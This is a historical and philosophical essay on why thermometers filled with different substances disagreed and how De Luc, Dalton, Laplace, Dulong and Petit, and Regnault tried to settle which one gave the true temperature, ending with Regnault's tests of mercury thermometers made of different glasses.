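# Disagreeing thermometers and Regnault's criterion of comparability

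## Why thermometers set to the same fixed points disagreed

In a thermometer, heat changes some property of the material inside, called the thermometric substance, and a scale converts that change into degrees. The property is usually the volume of a liquid or the pressure of trapped air. Between 1600 and 1750 instrument makers tried air, alcohol, linseed oil and mercury, and they came to set their instruments by the freezing and boiling points of water. Two thermometers with different substances then agreed at those two temperatures, because their makers had set them to match there, but disagreed at almost every temperature in between. No theory of heat available before the middle of the nineteenth century could be used to settle which was right. In the 1840s the French experimenter Victor Regnault found a way to choose among them without such a theory.

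### From thermoscope to thermometer

The earliest instruments, called thermoscopes, showed which of two things was hotter but gave no meaningful number of degrees. The article *Thermometer* in the 1842 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* describes the oldest kind, a glass ball full of air on a long tube whose lower end stood in coloured liquid. When the air warmed, it expanded and pushed the liquid down. Changes in atmospheric pressure also moved the liquid, so around the mid-seventeenth century the Florentine Academy switched to alcohol in a sealed tube.

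A thermoscope is crude, but it can correct the senses. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a lukewarm basin, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The thermoscope stands at the same level on both sides of the basin. But a result obtained with a thermoscope in one workshop could not be carried over to another. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept his own standard, without reference to anyone else's, according to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the 2004 book of that name by Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science.

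The solution was the fixed point, a reproducible event that people assume always happens at the same temperature. The notes list some twenty proposals made between about 1600 and 1771, including melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water that a still hand could bear. A thermoscope is enough to test a proposed fixed point. To test melting ice, for example, one dips the thermoscope into it on many occasions and checks whether the column returns to the same scratch on the glass.

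Water does not always boil at the same temperature. It boils at a lower temperature when the atmospheric pressure drops, a problem that could be solved by agreeing on a standard pressure. A committee that the Royal Society of London appointed in 1776 recommended 29.8 inches of mercury. But pressure was not the only cause of variation. *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (Chang, 2007) describes a thermometer from the 1750s by the royal instrument maker George Adams, marked with two boiling points, about 204 °F, where water begins to boil, and 212 °F, where it boils vehemently. In the 1810s the chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 101.2 °C in a glass vessel and at 100 °C in a metal one. Chang repeated the comparison in a modern laboratory and easily found differences of 3 °C between vessels.

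Dissolved air mattered even more. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher who sat on the committee, had spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive the air out of it. According to the University of Cambridge's *De Luc's work on boiling*, this water reached 112.2 °C at normal pressure before it boiled off explosively. De Luc and his successors measured such superheating with thermometers whose upper mark was itself set by boiling water. They could do this because ordinary water, full of air, in an ordinary and slightly dirty pot, boils steadily enough to set a mark that can then be used to study the unusual cases.

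The committee chiefly recommended hanging the thermometer in the steam rather than in the water. According to the University of Cambridge's *If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?*, the steam's temperature hardly changed with the depth of the water or the speed of boiling. The members did not agree on why. Henry Cavendish, who chaired the committee, offered an explanation, but De Luc doubted it even though he accepted the procedure. The University of Cambridge's *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?* describes later experiments. In 1842 François Marcet found that steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100 °C even when the water below it was hotter than 105 °C. Around 1880 John Aitken showed that steam in dust-free air can cool below its normal condensing temperature without turning to water, so the steam point is steady partly because ordinary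 air contains dust.

### What even division assumes

With two fixed points in hand, the maker marks 0 at melting ice and 100 at steam and divides the space between them into a hundred equal parts. If V is the volume of the substance, V₀ its volume at the lower point and V₁₀₀ its volume at the upper, the reading is

t = 100(V − V₀)/(V₁₀₀ − V₀)

In Isaac Newton's linseed-oil thermometer of 1701, oil that filled 10,000 parts in thawing snow filled 10,256 at the heat of the human body and 10,725 in strongly boiling water. The formula gives a body heat of 100 × 256/725, or about 35 degrees. Newton also took degrees of heat to be proportional to the expansion of the oil, but he set body heat at 12, which put boiling water at 34.

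Rearranged, the formula becomes V = V₀ + t(V₁₀₀ − V₀)/100. Every degree adds the same volume, one hundredth of the total expansion. Each substance therefore expands uniformly when its own thermometer supplies the temperatures, and it would do so whatever the substance, since nothing about oil or mercury went into the algebra. A maker who tests mercury for uniform expansion with a mercury thermometer is certain to find it perfect. (In a real instrument V is the apparent volume, because the glass expands as well.)

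Equal division is also only one way to assign numbers to volumes. The chemist John Dalton proposed a scale on which equal steps of temperature multiply the pressure of a gas by equal factors, 1.0179 for every ten degrees. Rescaled to run from 0 to 100 between the usual fixed points, Dalton's rule is t = 100 log(P/P₀)/log(P₁₀₀/P₀), where P is the pressure. The pressure of air rises by about 36.65 per cent between freezing and boiling, so when an evenly divided air thermometer reads 50, Dalton's rule gives about 54 for the same air in the same bulb.

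The physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach, in *Critique of the Concept of Temperature*, considered Dalton's rule admissible. He counted three conventions in any such scale: using volume to indicate how hot a thing is, choosing a substance, and choosing the rule that assigns numbers to volumes. Thermometer makers mostly agreed about the first and third but disagreed about the substance. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, in its notes on the second chapter of Chang's book, reproduces his figures for the size of the resulting gaps. Each row gives the readings of three thermometers in the same situation, in degrees centigrade.

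| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

(Alcohol in an open dish boils well below 100 °C. In a sealed tube the pressure above the liquid largely prevents it from boiling, so the upper mark is attainable.)

Gaps this large come from the substances, not from errors in the fixed points. An error of one degree in the upper mark shifts the middle of the scale by half a degree, but the alcohol and mercury thermometers differ there by 6 degrees and the water and mercury thermometers by 24. The formula implies that two thermometers agree at every temperature only if the volume of one substance is a linear function of the volume of the other, and for these three liquids it is not. An observer can establish that the relation is not linear without any concept of temperature, by measuring the lengths of two columns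 side by side with a ruler.

The table gives no reason to treat its first column, the mercury readings, as the temperature and the other two as errors. Measured against mercury, alcohol looks irregular, since it rises 22, 22, 26 and then 30 of its own degrees while mercury rises 25 each time. But someone who trusted alcohol would find that mercury rises 1.14 degrees for each alcohol degree near freezing and only 0.83 near boiling, and would conclude that mercury expands less per degree as it gets hotter.

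Water has a worse defect, because it contracts as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C and only then begins to expand, slowly at first. When a water thermometer is taken out of melting ice and gently heated, its column sinks a little below the zero mark, then rises and passes the mark again at about 8 °C. In that range two different temperatures give the same reading, and a warmer body can give a lower reading than a colder one, so water fails there even as a thermoscope. Observers can detect this fault without deciding which temperature scale is right, since the column reverses direction as they keep adding heat.

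### Order, intervals and ratios

A classification of scales that the psychologist S. S. Stevens published in 1946 helps to specify what the thermometers disagreed about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes the scales by how much their numbers can be changed without losing information about the world. The marks on a thermoscope form an ordinal scale. They record which of two bodies is hotter, so they can be relabelled in any way that keeps the order. Celsius and Fahrenheit are meant as interval scales, on which equal differences in number stand for equal differences in temperature. One may multiply every number by a constant and add another constant, as in °F = 9/5 × °C + 32, but one may not stretch some parts of the scale more than others. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale. Its zero is not arbitrary, so its numbers can only be multiplied by a constant.

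A body at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the two-to-one ratio disappears when the same temperatures are given in Fahrenheit, as 140 °F and 86 °F.

In these terms, the mercury and alcohol thermometers agree as ordinal scales, since whenever one rises, so does the other, but they disagree about intervals. As a bath warms from the second row of the table to the third, and then to the fourth, the mercury thermometer rises 25 degrees each time, while the alcohol thermometer rises 22 and then 26. So nobody had shown that the evenly spaced marks on the tube corresponded to equal changes in temperature. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) argues that the distinction between instruments that register order and instruments that register quantity became possible only through the work of the Scottish chemist Joseph Black, around 1760, when numbered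 thermometers had been in use for decades.

Ratios of temperatures were even harder to establish, because they depend on where the zero is. Extending an evenly divided air scale downwards gives a seemingly natural zero at −273 °C, where the pressure of the air would reach zero. But Mach pointed out that the same reasoning applied to the expansion of mercury puts the zero near −5000 °C, and that on Dalton's scale the pressure never reaches zero.

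### The circularity problem

The obvious remedy is to find out which substance really does expand evenly with temperature. Chang's analysis of why this fails has four steps:

1. We want to measure a quantity X, here temperature.
2. We cannot observe X directly, so we infer it from something that we can observe, Y, here the volume of the mercury.
3. The inference needs a law that gives X as a function of Y, X = f(Y).
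4. We cannot discover or test the form of f by experiment, because that would take values of X as well as values of Y, and X is what we do not yet know how to measure.

To check how a substance expands with temperature, one already needs a trusted thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law.

One reply is that an experimenter can use a different instrument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Allan Franklin and colleagues, who argued in 1989 that testing thermal expansion with a mercury thermometer is not viciously circular, because one can calibrate the mercury thermometer against a gas thermometer, which does not depend on the law under test. This works for a laboratory that already has a gas thermometer it trusts, but in 1800 it raised the same question about the gas. Granados Mateo points out in *How scientists made temperature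 measurable* that knowing a gas behaves in the right way seems to require a trustworthy thermometer already.

Good experimenters lost sight of the fact that whether a material expands uniformly depends on the thermometer used to judge it. Mach quotes Pierre Dulong and Alexis Petit, whose measurements of expansion he admired, remarking in 1817 on how far glass "departs from uniformity" at high temperatures, and asks by what criterion they could have judged that. Their criterion was the thermometer they were using as a standard, so they could judge only how glass expands relative to that thermometer's substance.

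Four attitudes to the problem are possible, and philosophers worked some of them out fully only much later. Under operationalism, each type of thermometer defines its own quantity, such as mercury-temperature or alcohol-temperature, so the table records three different quantities and there is no conflict. The physicist Percy Bridgman stated this view most sharply in 1927, though he conceded that several operations may share a name if their results agree within experimental error, which readings of 50 and 26 do not. The view has serious drawbacks. An instrument that defines its quantity cannot be wrong, and the number of quantities has no obvious limit. According to the Britannica article, alcohol thermometers differ so much among themselves that no single correction table will fit them all, so a strict operationalist would have to count a separate temperature for every strength of spirit.

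Simple conventionalism allows only one quantity but lets us pick any instrument to define it. This is close to Mach's position. He thought that his predecessors had been chasing "a sort of Platonic Idea of temperature" behind the readings, and that there is no fact about which substance expands evenly until someone chooses a standard substance. His view is hard to fault as a diagnosis of the circularity, but it leaves out much of what thermometer makers did. They gave reasons for their choices and revised them when they found better ones. Mach himself asked for a scale that anyone could reproduce accurately and compare everywhere, and a convention alone does not guarantee that.

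A more demanding conventionalist would choose the thermometer that makes the laws of thermal physics simplest. The laws of expansion cannot settle the choice, because whichever substance we adopt will expand linearly with temperature on its own scale, and the others will not. Other laws might, such as those for how heat spreads or what happens when hot and cold bodies mix. But around 1800 those laws were in dispute, and experimenters used thermometers to test them.

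Realists hold that temperature exists independently of our instruments and that at most one of the thermometers reads it correctly. The circularity is a real obstacle only for them, because only they need the true form of f. They can also explain more easily than holders of the other views why people speak of a thermometer's error and try to reduce it. Most investigators before Regnault wrote as realists, including those who admitted that they were stuck. Gay-Lussac wrote in 1802 that nobody knew how the degrees of a thermometer were related to quantities of heat, and forty years later the Britannica article still held that every substance properly tested expands in a higher ratio than the heat it receives. A realist in that position needed to produce a known temperature between the fixed points without reading it off a thermometer, and De Luc thought he could do this by mixing hot and cold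 water in measured amounts.

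## De Luc's mixing test and the theories of heat it relied on

A pound of water at the boiling point mixed with a pound at the freezing point should end up halfway between the two temperatures. De Luc used this expectation to test thermometers. He calculated the temperature a mixture should have and compared it with the readings of thermometers placed in the mixture. The only temperatures he needed for the calculation were those of the two fixed points, which thermometer makers had already set by definition.

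According to *Difficulties and Refinements*, a history of the thermometer's improvement, the French Académie praised De Luc's manuscript extravagantly in 1762, and he then spent ten years adding to it. He published it in Geneva in 1772, in two volumes, as *Recherches sur les modifications de l'atmosphère*. The mathematician Lambert complained that De Luc could have said four times as much in a quarter of the length.

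### A temperature found by arithmetic

De Luc's scale ran from 0 at melting ice to 80 at boiling water, so one of his degrees equals 1.25 °C. If m₁ pounds of water at temperature t₁ meet m₂ pounds at t₂, the calculated temperature of the mixture is

t = (m₁t₁ + m₂t₂)/(m₁ + m₂)

For one pound at 0 and one pound at 80, the formula gives 40. It assumes that the cold water gains all the heat the hot water loses. If one unit of heat warms a pound of water by one degree, the hot pound loses 40 units as it cools from 80 to 40, and the cold pound gains 40 as it warms from 0 to 40. Three pounds of cold water and one of hot give 20, and one pound of cold water and fifteen of hot give 75. By changing the proportions, an experimenter can in principle produce any temperature between the fixed points without reading it off an instrument.

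NYU's notes on Chang's book reproduce De Luc's results. At a calculated 40.0, thermometers filled with different liquids gave these readings:

| Liquid | Reading | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 38.6 | 1.4 |
| Olive oil | 37.8 | 2.2 |
| Camomile oil | 37.2 | 2.8 |
| Thyme oil | 37.0 | 3.0 |
| Saturated salt water | 34.9 | 5.1 |
| Spirit | 33.7 | 6.3 |
| Water | 19.2 | 20.8 |

Every liquid read below the calculated temperature, and mercury came closest to it. De Luc also checked mercury along the whole scale in steps of five calculated degrees. Mercury rose 4.6 of its own degrees in the first step above melting ice, 5.0 just below the middle and 5.3 in the last step before boiling. Its error was greatest around the middle of the scale, where it read at most 1.4 degrees (1.75 °C) too low. De Luc exclaimed that nature had certainly given us this mineral for making thermometers.

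De Luc accepted that mercury was imperfect, and his tables give a correction that changes a reading of 38.6 to 40. If the calculated column was right, he had measured how mercury expands with temperature without first trusting a thermometer, and so had avoided the circularity problem.

### What the calculation took for granted

The calculated column depends on two assumptions. The first is that heat is conserved, so the cold water gains whatever heat the hot water loses. The vessel absorbs some heat and the air carries some away, but an experimenter can reduce these losses, or estimate them by repeating the trial with different vessels and quantities.

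The other assumption is that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at every temperature, or, in later terms, that its specific heat is constant. De Luc called his calculated temperatures "degrees of real heat" and wrote them as z + 5, z + 10 and so on, where z is the unknown heat that water already contains at the melting point of ice. Each step of five degrees adds the same quantity of heat. But a thermometer is meant to measure temperature, and equal additions of heat raise the temperature equally only if the specific heat is constant.

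The difficulty is easier to see in symbols. Let h(T) be the heat contained in a pound of water at temperature T. Conservation of heat alone tells us that when equal weights at 0 and 80 mix, the final temperature T satisfies

h(T) = ½[h(0) + h(80)]

If h is a straight line, T is 40. If h gets steeper as the water warms, so that hot water needs more heat per degree than cold water, T is above 40. If h flattens out, T is below 40. Finding the shape of h requires measuring how much known amounts of heat raise the temperature of water at different points on the scale, which brings back the circularity problem.

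De Luc's numbers can therefore support a different conclusion. Suppose that mercury was exactly right and the mixture was at 38.6 degrees. Then the heat that the hot pound lost in cooling by 41.4 degrees warmed the cold pound by 38.6 degrees, so water would need about 7 per cent more heat per degree in the lower part of the range than in the upper (41.4/38.6 = 1.07). For the spirit thermometer to be right, the difference would have to be 37 per cent, and for the water thermometer, water would need more than three times as much heat per degree when cold as when hot. These last figures look implausibly large, and someone might reasonably reject the water thermometer for that reason. But a difference of 7 per cent is not implausible, and nothing in the experiment rules it out.

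### Dalton's correction upwards

To defend the straight line, De Luc needed a theory of heat. The leading theories of the time treated heat as a material fluid, called caloric, or as the effect of one. In *New System of Chemical Philosophy* (1808), Dalton thought caloric was most probably an elastic fluid whose particles repel each other but are attracted to all other bodies. He pictured upright cylinders of different widths, joined at the bottom by pipes and connected to a narrow tube. Water in the cylinders stands for caloric, the width of a cylinder for a body's capacity to hold caloric, and the level in the tube for temperature. Pouring in equal amounts of water raises the level by equal steps, and if real bodies behaved the same way, De Luc's arithmetic would be correct.

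Dalton thought that they did not, because bodies swell as they get hotter and their capacity for caloric grows with their bulk. In his picture, the cylinders widen as they fill. The idea belongs to a family of theories that go back to William Irvine (1743–1787), in which

amount of caloric = heat capacity × absolute temperature

and absolute temperature counts up from the point at which a body holds no caloric at all. If a body's capacity shrinks while its caloric stays the same, its temperature has to rise. Dalton applied this to the mixing test. When equal weights of water at 32 °F and 212 °F mix, the total volume falls by about one part in ninety. The contraction drives out heat, and this heat warms the mixture above the true mean.

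De Luc's mixture read about 119 °F on a mercury thermometer, three degrees below the arithmetical mean of 122 °F, and De Luc took the difference to be mercury's error. Dalton argued that the mixture was hotter than the true mean, so a body at the true mean would read lower still on mercury, perhaps as low as 110 °F. Mercury's error at the middle of the scale would then be 12 degrees rather than 3.

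Dalton got the figure of 110 from his own temperature scale, on which gas pressure rises by equal factors. The scale rested on his hypothesis that pure liquids expand as the square of the temperature, measured from their freezing point or point of greatest density. Mercury freezes at about −40 °F, so freezing water is 72 ordinary degrees above that point and boiling water is 252. The square roots of 72 and 252 are 8.485 and 15.874, and the midpoint between them is 12.180. Squaring this gives 148.3, and subtracting 40 gives 108.3 on the ordinary scale. Dalton added 1.7 degrees for the uneven expansion of glass, which brought the midpoint to 110. By his table, a mercury reading of 119 °F corresponds to a true temperature of about 131, so De Luc's mixture was about nine degrees hotter than De Luc had calculated.

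Dalton had reasons for the scale beyond the theory of capacity. On it, he reported, water and mercury expand by the same law, and the pressure of steam rises by equal factors over equal intervals, as that of air does. A cooling body's excess temperature also falls by equal factors in equal times, so it takes as long to drop from 1000 degrees above its surroundings to 100 as from 100 to 10. His calculated steam pressures differed from his measured ones by less than the equivalent of 2 °F anywhere between freezing and boiling. This is serious evidence for the scale as a simple way of organising the phenomena, because he had built only the law for liquids into it. But it does not show how much heat contracting water gives out, and Dalton conceded that nobody yet had the data to determine the effect of bulk on capacity in gases, let alone in liquids and solids.

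Attempts to put numbers into Irvine's equation also cast doubt on the theory, because they left absolute zero uncertain by thousands of degrees. Such a theory could hardly settle a disagreement of nine degrees. If a substance melts at absolute temperature T and its capacity increases by ΔC, it must absorb latent heat equal to ΔC × T, so dividing the latent heat by the change in capacity should give the distance down to absolute zero. Another set of NYU lecture notes lists the results. Irvine used water and ice to put the zero at −900 °F. Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace obtained values from −600 °C to −14,000 °C, and Dalton's ranged from −4000 °F to −11,000 °F.

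### Haüy's correction downwards

Lavoisier and his followers held a different theory, in which caloric exists in two states. Free caloric raises a body's temperature and acts on a thermometer. Combined caloric has joined chemically with the particles of matter and does not affect temperature. Heating a pound of water by one degree therefore takes the caloric needed to raise its temperature plus whatever caloric combines with the water as it expands.

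The mineralogist René-Just Haüy used this theory against De Luc in his 1803 physics textbook, *Traité élémentaire de physique*, written for the French national lycées. As NYU summarises the argument, the molecules of cold water are closer together and attract each other more strongly, so pushing them apart takes more combined caloric, and cold water needs more heat per degree than hot water. In De Luc's mixture, the heat given up by the hot half would not bring the cold half up to 40, and the mixture would settle somewhat lower.

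On Haüy's account, mercury could be more accurate than De Luc had thought, or even read too high rather than too low if the effect was large enough, whereas on Dalton's it was much less accurate. Both men accepted that heat is conserved and could cite the same reading of 38.6. They disagreed about whether h gets steeper or flatter as water warms, and each appealed to invisible changes in how water holds caloric. Mixing other quantities of water to decide between them would have involved the same unknown function, h, in every mixture.

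### Laplace's argument for air

Gases seemed to avoid the dispute. Their particles are far apart, so the attraction between them should be weak, and on the chemical theory a gas should need little caloric to overcome it. Gay-Lussac and Dalton had also found in 1802 that all gases expand by the same fraction of their volume over the same rise in temperature. This suggested that the expansion depended only on temperature, not on the type of gas. But Chang points out that a quantity can depend only on temperature without being proportional to it, and Dalton himself denied that the expansion was uniform.

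In 1821 Laplace tried to supply the missing proof by deriving the behaviour of gases from the forces between particles of caloric. According to Whewell, the English historian of science, the hypothesis was that each particle of a body attracts caloric, which collects around it. Laplace also assumed that caloric repels caloric, that this repulsion acts only over imperceptibly small distances, and that in a gas all the attractive forces are negligible by comparison.

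Let ρ be the density of the gas and c the free caloric held by each molecule. Two molecules repel each other in proportion to the product of their caloric, c². The pressure that one thin layer of gas exerts on another depends on how many molecules each layer contains, which brings in ρ². So the pressure is

P = K₁ρ²c²

where K₁ is a constant.

For temperature, Laplace imagined an enclosure crossed in every direction by rays of caloric passing between its walls and the bodies inside. He defined temperature, T, as the density of this caloric in transit. A molecule at a steady temperature has to emit as much caloric as it absorbs. What it absorbs is proportional to T. It emits because the caloric of the surrounding molecules, which is proportional to ρc, drives off some of its own caloric, c. Setting emission equal to absorption gives

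T = K₂ρc²

Dividing the first equation by the second removes c, the quantity nobody could measure, and leaves P = (K₁/K₂)ρT. For a fixed mass of gas, density is inversely proportional to volume, so

P = KT/V

At constant pressure, the volume of a gas is proportional to its temperature, so Laplace concluded that the air thermometer was the true thermometer of nature.

The derivation reproduces the gas laws that experimenters already knew, including Boyle's law that pressure is proportional to density at a fixed temperature. This success gives less support to the air thermometer than it appears to. In one version Laplace left the absorbed caloric as an unspecified function of temperature, Π(t), and obtained P = iρΠ(t), where i is a constant for each gas. Boyle's law and the equal expansion of all gases follow from this equation whatever the function is. Volume becomes proportional to temperature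 only if we take Π(t) itself as the temperature, a step that Laplace called natural. No measurement of gases could confirm that step, because the known laws hold equally well without it.

Laplace's physical premises were no easier to test. Attempts to condense caloric in empty space had produced no detectable effect, which he attributed to its extreme thinness. He did not explain how repulsion detaches caloric from a molecule, and he did not know the law of force between two particles of caloric, which is hidden in the constant K₁. He treated the attractions in a gas as negligible partly because he could no longer derive the gas laws when he included them.

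A dispute over the heat content of air shows how much freedom this left. Experiments by Gay-Lussac and Welter indicated that the specific heat of air at constant pressure exceeds its specific heat at constant volume by a nearly constant ratio, k, of about 1.375. The 1842 Britannica article *Thermometer* derived from this an equation for the total heat q in a mass of air at pressure p and density ρ:

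ρ ∂q/∂ρ + kp ∂q/∂p = 0

Laplace and his followers chose a solution in which, at constant pressure, heat is proportional to volume, as the air thermometer requires. The article called this choice an extravagant inconsistency and insisted on a logarithmic solution, in which equal additions of heat multiply the volume by equal factors. Dalton reached the same conclusion by another route. Any function of p^(1/k)/ρ satisfies the equation, so both sides were making an assumption about heat that did not follow from the measured ratio.

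### Dulong and Petit compare air with mercury

While Laplace was trying to prove that air expands uniformly, other physicists measured how far air and mercury thermometers disagree. Dulong and Petit extended the comparison well above the boiling point of water, where the differences are larger. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot reported their first results to the Institut de France in 1815, and *Extrait d'un Rapport fait par M. Biot* describes the apparatus.

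They heated a metal trough of oil on a furnace. Because a liquid heated from below is not equally hot at every depth, they laid the tube of air and the mercury thermometer horizontally, side by side in the same layer, and stirred the oil with paddles. The air tube ended in a fine open tip, through which air escaped as it expanded. At the chosen temperature they read the mercury thermometer, sealed the tip with a blowpipe and noted the atmospheric pressure. They let the tube cool in another room and broke the tip under mercury, which rose to fill the space left by the contracting air. They weighed the tube with this mercury in it, and again when it was full of mercury, to find the volumes of the hot and the cold air. In a second series they left the tip unsealed and dipped it into dry mercury while the tube cooled, and the results agreed with those of the first series.

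Up to 100 °C, Dulong and Petit found no noticeable difference between the air and mercury thermometers. Above that, the mercury thermometer read higher, and when it read 300 °C, the air thermometer read 292 °C. They also made a thermometer from two rulers of different metals fastened together at one end, so that the difference in their expansion moved a fine scale at the other. According to Biot, when the air thermometer read 300 °C, the mercury thermometer read 310 °C and the metal thermometer 320 °C.

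Biot had expected mercury to expand at an increasing rate compared with air. Liquids that boil at lower temperatures expand faster and faster compared with mercury as they approach their boiling points, and he inferred by analogy that mercury would do the same compared with something more stable. He considered dry air the substance most likely to expand in proportion to the heat added, because it does not change state at any temperature the experimenters could reach. Dulong and Petit's results for the metals surprised him. They weighed the mercury that an iron vessel could hold at different temperatures, and the results indicated that mercury, iron and glass all expand at increasing rates compared with air.

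So air differed from the liquids and solids, and physicists who already favoured it could take this as support. But Biot saw that this comparison, like the one between mercury and alcohol, could not by itself show which substance expanded irregularly. He wrote that air was perhaps the only one of these substances that expanded uniformly, and that someone still had to measure how its expansion at high temperatures related to quantities of heat.

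Between the fixed points, the new results were also hard to reconcile with the old ones. If air and mercury agree from 0 to 100 °C, an air thermometer in De Luc's mixture of equal weights would have shown about 48 °C, as mercury did, rather than the calculated 50 °C. A follower of De Luc would then have to conclude that air was as irregular as mercury, while a follower of Laplace would have to conclude that De Luc's calculation was wrong. Dalton did not accept that air and mercury agree. In his own experiments, dry air completed half its expansion when the mercury thermometer read 117 or 118 °F (47 or 48 °C), not the 50 °C that agreement would require.

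The specific heat of water varies by only about one per cent between freezing and boiling, so De Luc's second assumption was nearly correct, and much of mercury's shortfall in his tables probably came from heat that escaped during the mixing. But physicists needed better thermometers than his to establish this.

By 1836 French physicists had abandoned at least Dalton's version of the theory. Regnault listed the comparison of mercury and air thermometers among his topics in *Programme de physique sur la mesure des températures*, an outline for his doctoral examination. There he called Dalton's law inexact. The law held that a body's capacity for heat grows in proportion to its volume. When Regnault took up the comparison in the 1840s, he looked for a test that required no assumption about specific heat or caloric.

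## Regnault's comparisons of mercury and air thermometers

Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another. He calibrated each one at the freezing and boiling points of water, varied some incidental feature, such as the glass of a mercury thermometer or the density of the air in an air thermometer, and compared their readings in the same bath at higher temperatures. Mercury thermometers made of different glasses came to differ by 6.5 degrees, and air thermometers containing air at different densities by about 0.3 degrees. On this evidence he adopted the air thermometer for all his work above 100 °C.

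### Data for steam engines

Henri Victor Regnault (1810–1878) was the son of an army captain who died of his wounds in Napoleon's Russian campaign of 1812. His mother died soon after, and one of his father's fellow officers looked after the orphans, according to a eulogy from the Académie des sciences. Regnault entered the École Polytechnique in 1830, made his name as a chemist, and in 1841 became professor of physics at the Collège de France.

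The Minister of Public Works commissioned Regnault's research on heat, on the advice of a government commission on steam engines. The results appeared between 1847 and 1870 as the *Relation des expériences*, in three volumes and an atlas of plates. Its full title gives the purpose as determining the principal laws and numerical data needed for steam engine calculations. To calculate how much work an engine can do, an engineer needs the pressure of steam at each temperature and the heat required to produce it. The 1847 volume supplied both, for temperatures up to 230 °C. It also contained a revised version of Regnault's studies of how gases expand, and a memoir on thermometers.

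A steam table can be no more accurate than the thermometer used to make it. Near 230 °C, two mercury thermometers made of different glass could differ by more than 2 degrees, and a 2-degree change at that temperature alters the pressure of steam by nearly 4 per cent. Regnault therefore had to choose a thermometer before he could produce steam tables for engineers.

Regnault had already found that the accepted value for the expansion of air was wrong. For decades physicists had used Gay-Lussac's figure, which was that air expands between freezing and boiling by 0.375 of its volume at freezing. The Swedish physicist Fredrik Rudberg then obtained about 0.3646. In 1842 Regnault published two memoirs on the question, which appear in English in *The Expansion of Gases by Heat* (1902), a collection of papers by Dalton, Gay-Lussac and others. He measured the coefficient by four methods, so that an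 error peculiar to one apparatus would make its result differ from the others. He found that the pressure of air kept at constant volume rises over the same range by 0.3665 of its value at freezing. He also tried to repeat Gay-Lussac's experiment, in which a short plug of mercury sealed the gas in a narrow tube, but could not get steady results, evidently because air leaked past the plug.

### The requirement of comparability

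Regnault's condition for a good thermometer was comparability. A kind of thermometer is comparable if all instruments of that kind give the same reading whenever they are in the same situation, whatever their other differences. In symbols, if tₐ(s) is the reading of instrument a in situation s, then

tₐ(s) = t_b(s)

for every situation s and every pair of instruments a and b of that kind, to within the error of observation.

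To check this, the experimenter only has to make both bulbs equally hot, which stirring the bath can do, and then read the two thermometers. The experimenter doesn't need to know the bath's true temperature or a law of expansion, or to assume, as De Luc did, that water takes the same heat per degree throughout the scale. The requirement does rest on the assumption that a body has only one temperature at a time, so two thermometers that give different numbers in the same bath cannot both be right.

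Comparability is necessary but not sufficient for accuracy. If two instruments of the same kind disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but instruments that all agree may share the same error.

Each thermometer also needed its own fixed points, so Regnault determined the freezing and boiling points separately for each one, rather than measuring the expansion of one gas and using that coefficient to graduate every other gas thermometer. William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin), who had studied under Regnault, drew attention to this detail in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848). Separate calibration guarantees that the thermometers agree at 0 and 100, so the comparison tests only whether they agree at other temperatures.

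### Mercury in different kinds of glass

Instrument makers knew that a mercury thermometer registers the expansion of the mercury minus that of its glass bulb. If glass and mercury both expanded evenly, calibrating the thermometer at two fixed points would correct for the expansion of the glass. Regnault tested whether the glass still affected readings in practice.

Dixon, in *A Treatise on Heat* (1849), a textbook for students in Dublin, describes three of the thermometers. The first was a piece of ordinary thermometer tube with a ball blown at the end. The second was a small globe of the same sort of glass joined to a capillary tube, and the third had a ball blown on a tube of crystal, a glass rich in lead. The balls had nearly the same diameter and the tubes nearly the same bore. Regnault read these thermometers by weight. He filled each one with mercury at 0 °C, heated it, and weighed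 the mercury that overflowed from the open tip. The weight showed how much more the mercury had expanded than the glass.

The table gives Regnault's results for four kinds of glass, as reproduced in NYU's notes on Chang's book. Each row gives the readings for one situation in degrees centigrade. The first column is for an air thermometer and the others are for mercury thermometers.

| Air | Ordinary glass | Swedish glass | Green glass | Crystal |
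|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 150 | 149.80 | 150.15 | 150.30 | 150.40 |
| 200 | 199.70 | 200.50 | 200.80 | 201.25 |
| 250 | 250.05 | 251.44 | 251.85 | 253.00 |
| 300 | 301.08 | – | – | 305.72 |
| 350 | 354.00 | – | – | 360.50 |

The textbook *High Temperatures* gives the same figures as differences from the air thermometer. It also includes a green glass mercury thermometer, which read 3.50 degrees higher than the air thermometer at 300 degrees, and calls the Swedish glass Bohemian.

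Mercury thermometers fail Regnault's criterion regardless of the air thermometer, because those made from different kinds of glass disagree with each other. The first column only identifies the bath. Mercury thermometers of crystal and ordinary glass differ by 0.60 degrees at 150, 2.95 at 250 and 6.50 at 350. *High Temperatures* reports that the disagreement never exceeds 0.30 degrees between 0 and 100, so makers of thermometers for ordinary use had little reason to notice it.

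The mercury thermometers disagree because their glasses expand differently. Between freezing and boiling, mercury expands by about 0.018 of its volume and the glasses by 0.0021 to 0.0027, so the expansion of the bulb offsets 12 to 15 per cent of the mercury's. Mercury also expands faster at high temperatures, as measured by an air thermometer. A crystal bulb expands relatively little, and its rate of expansion does not rise fast enough to compensate, so the thermometer reads well above the air thermometer. The rate for ordinary glass rises much more steeply, which cancels most of the effect of the mercury's faster expansion. From 150 to 200 °C, the glass overcompensates and the thermometer reads slightly below the air thermometer.

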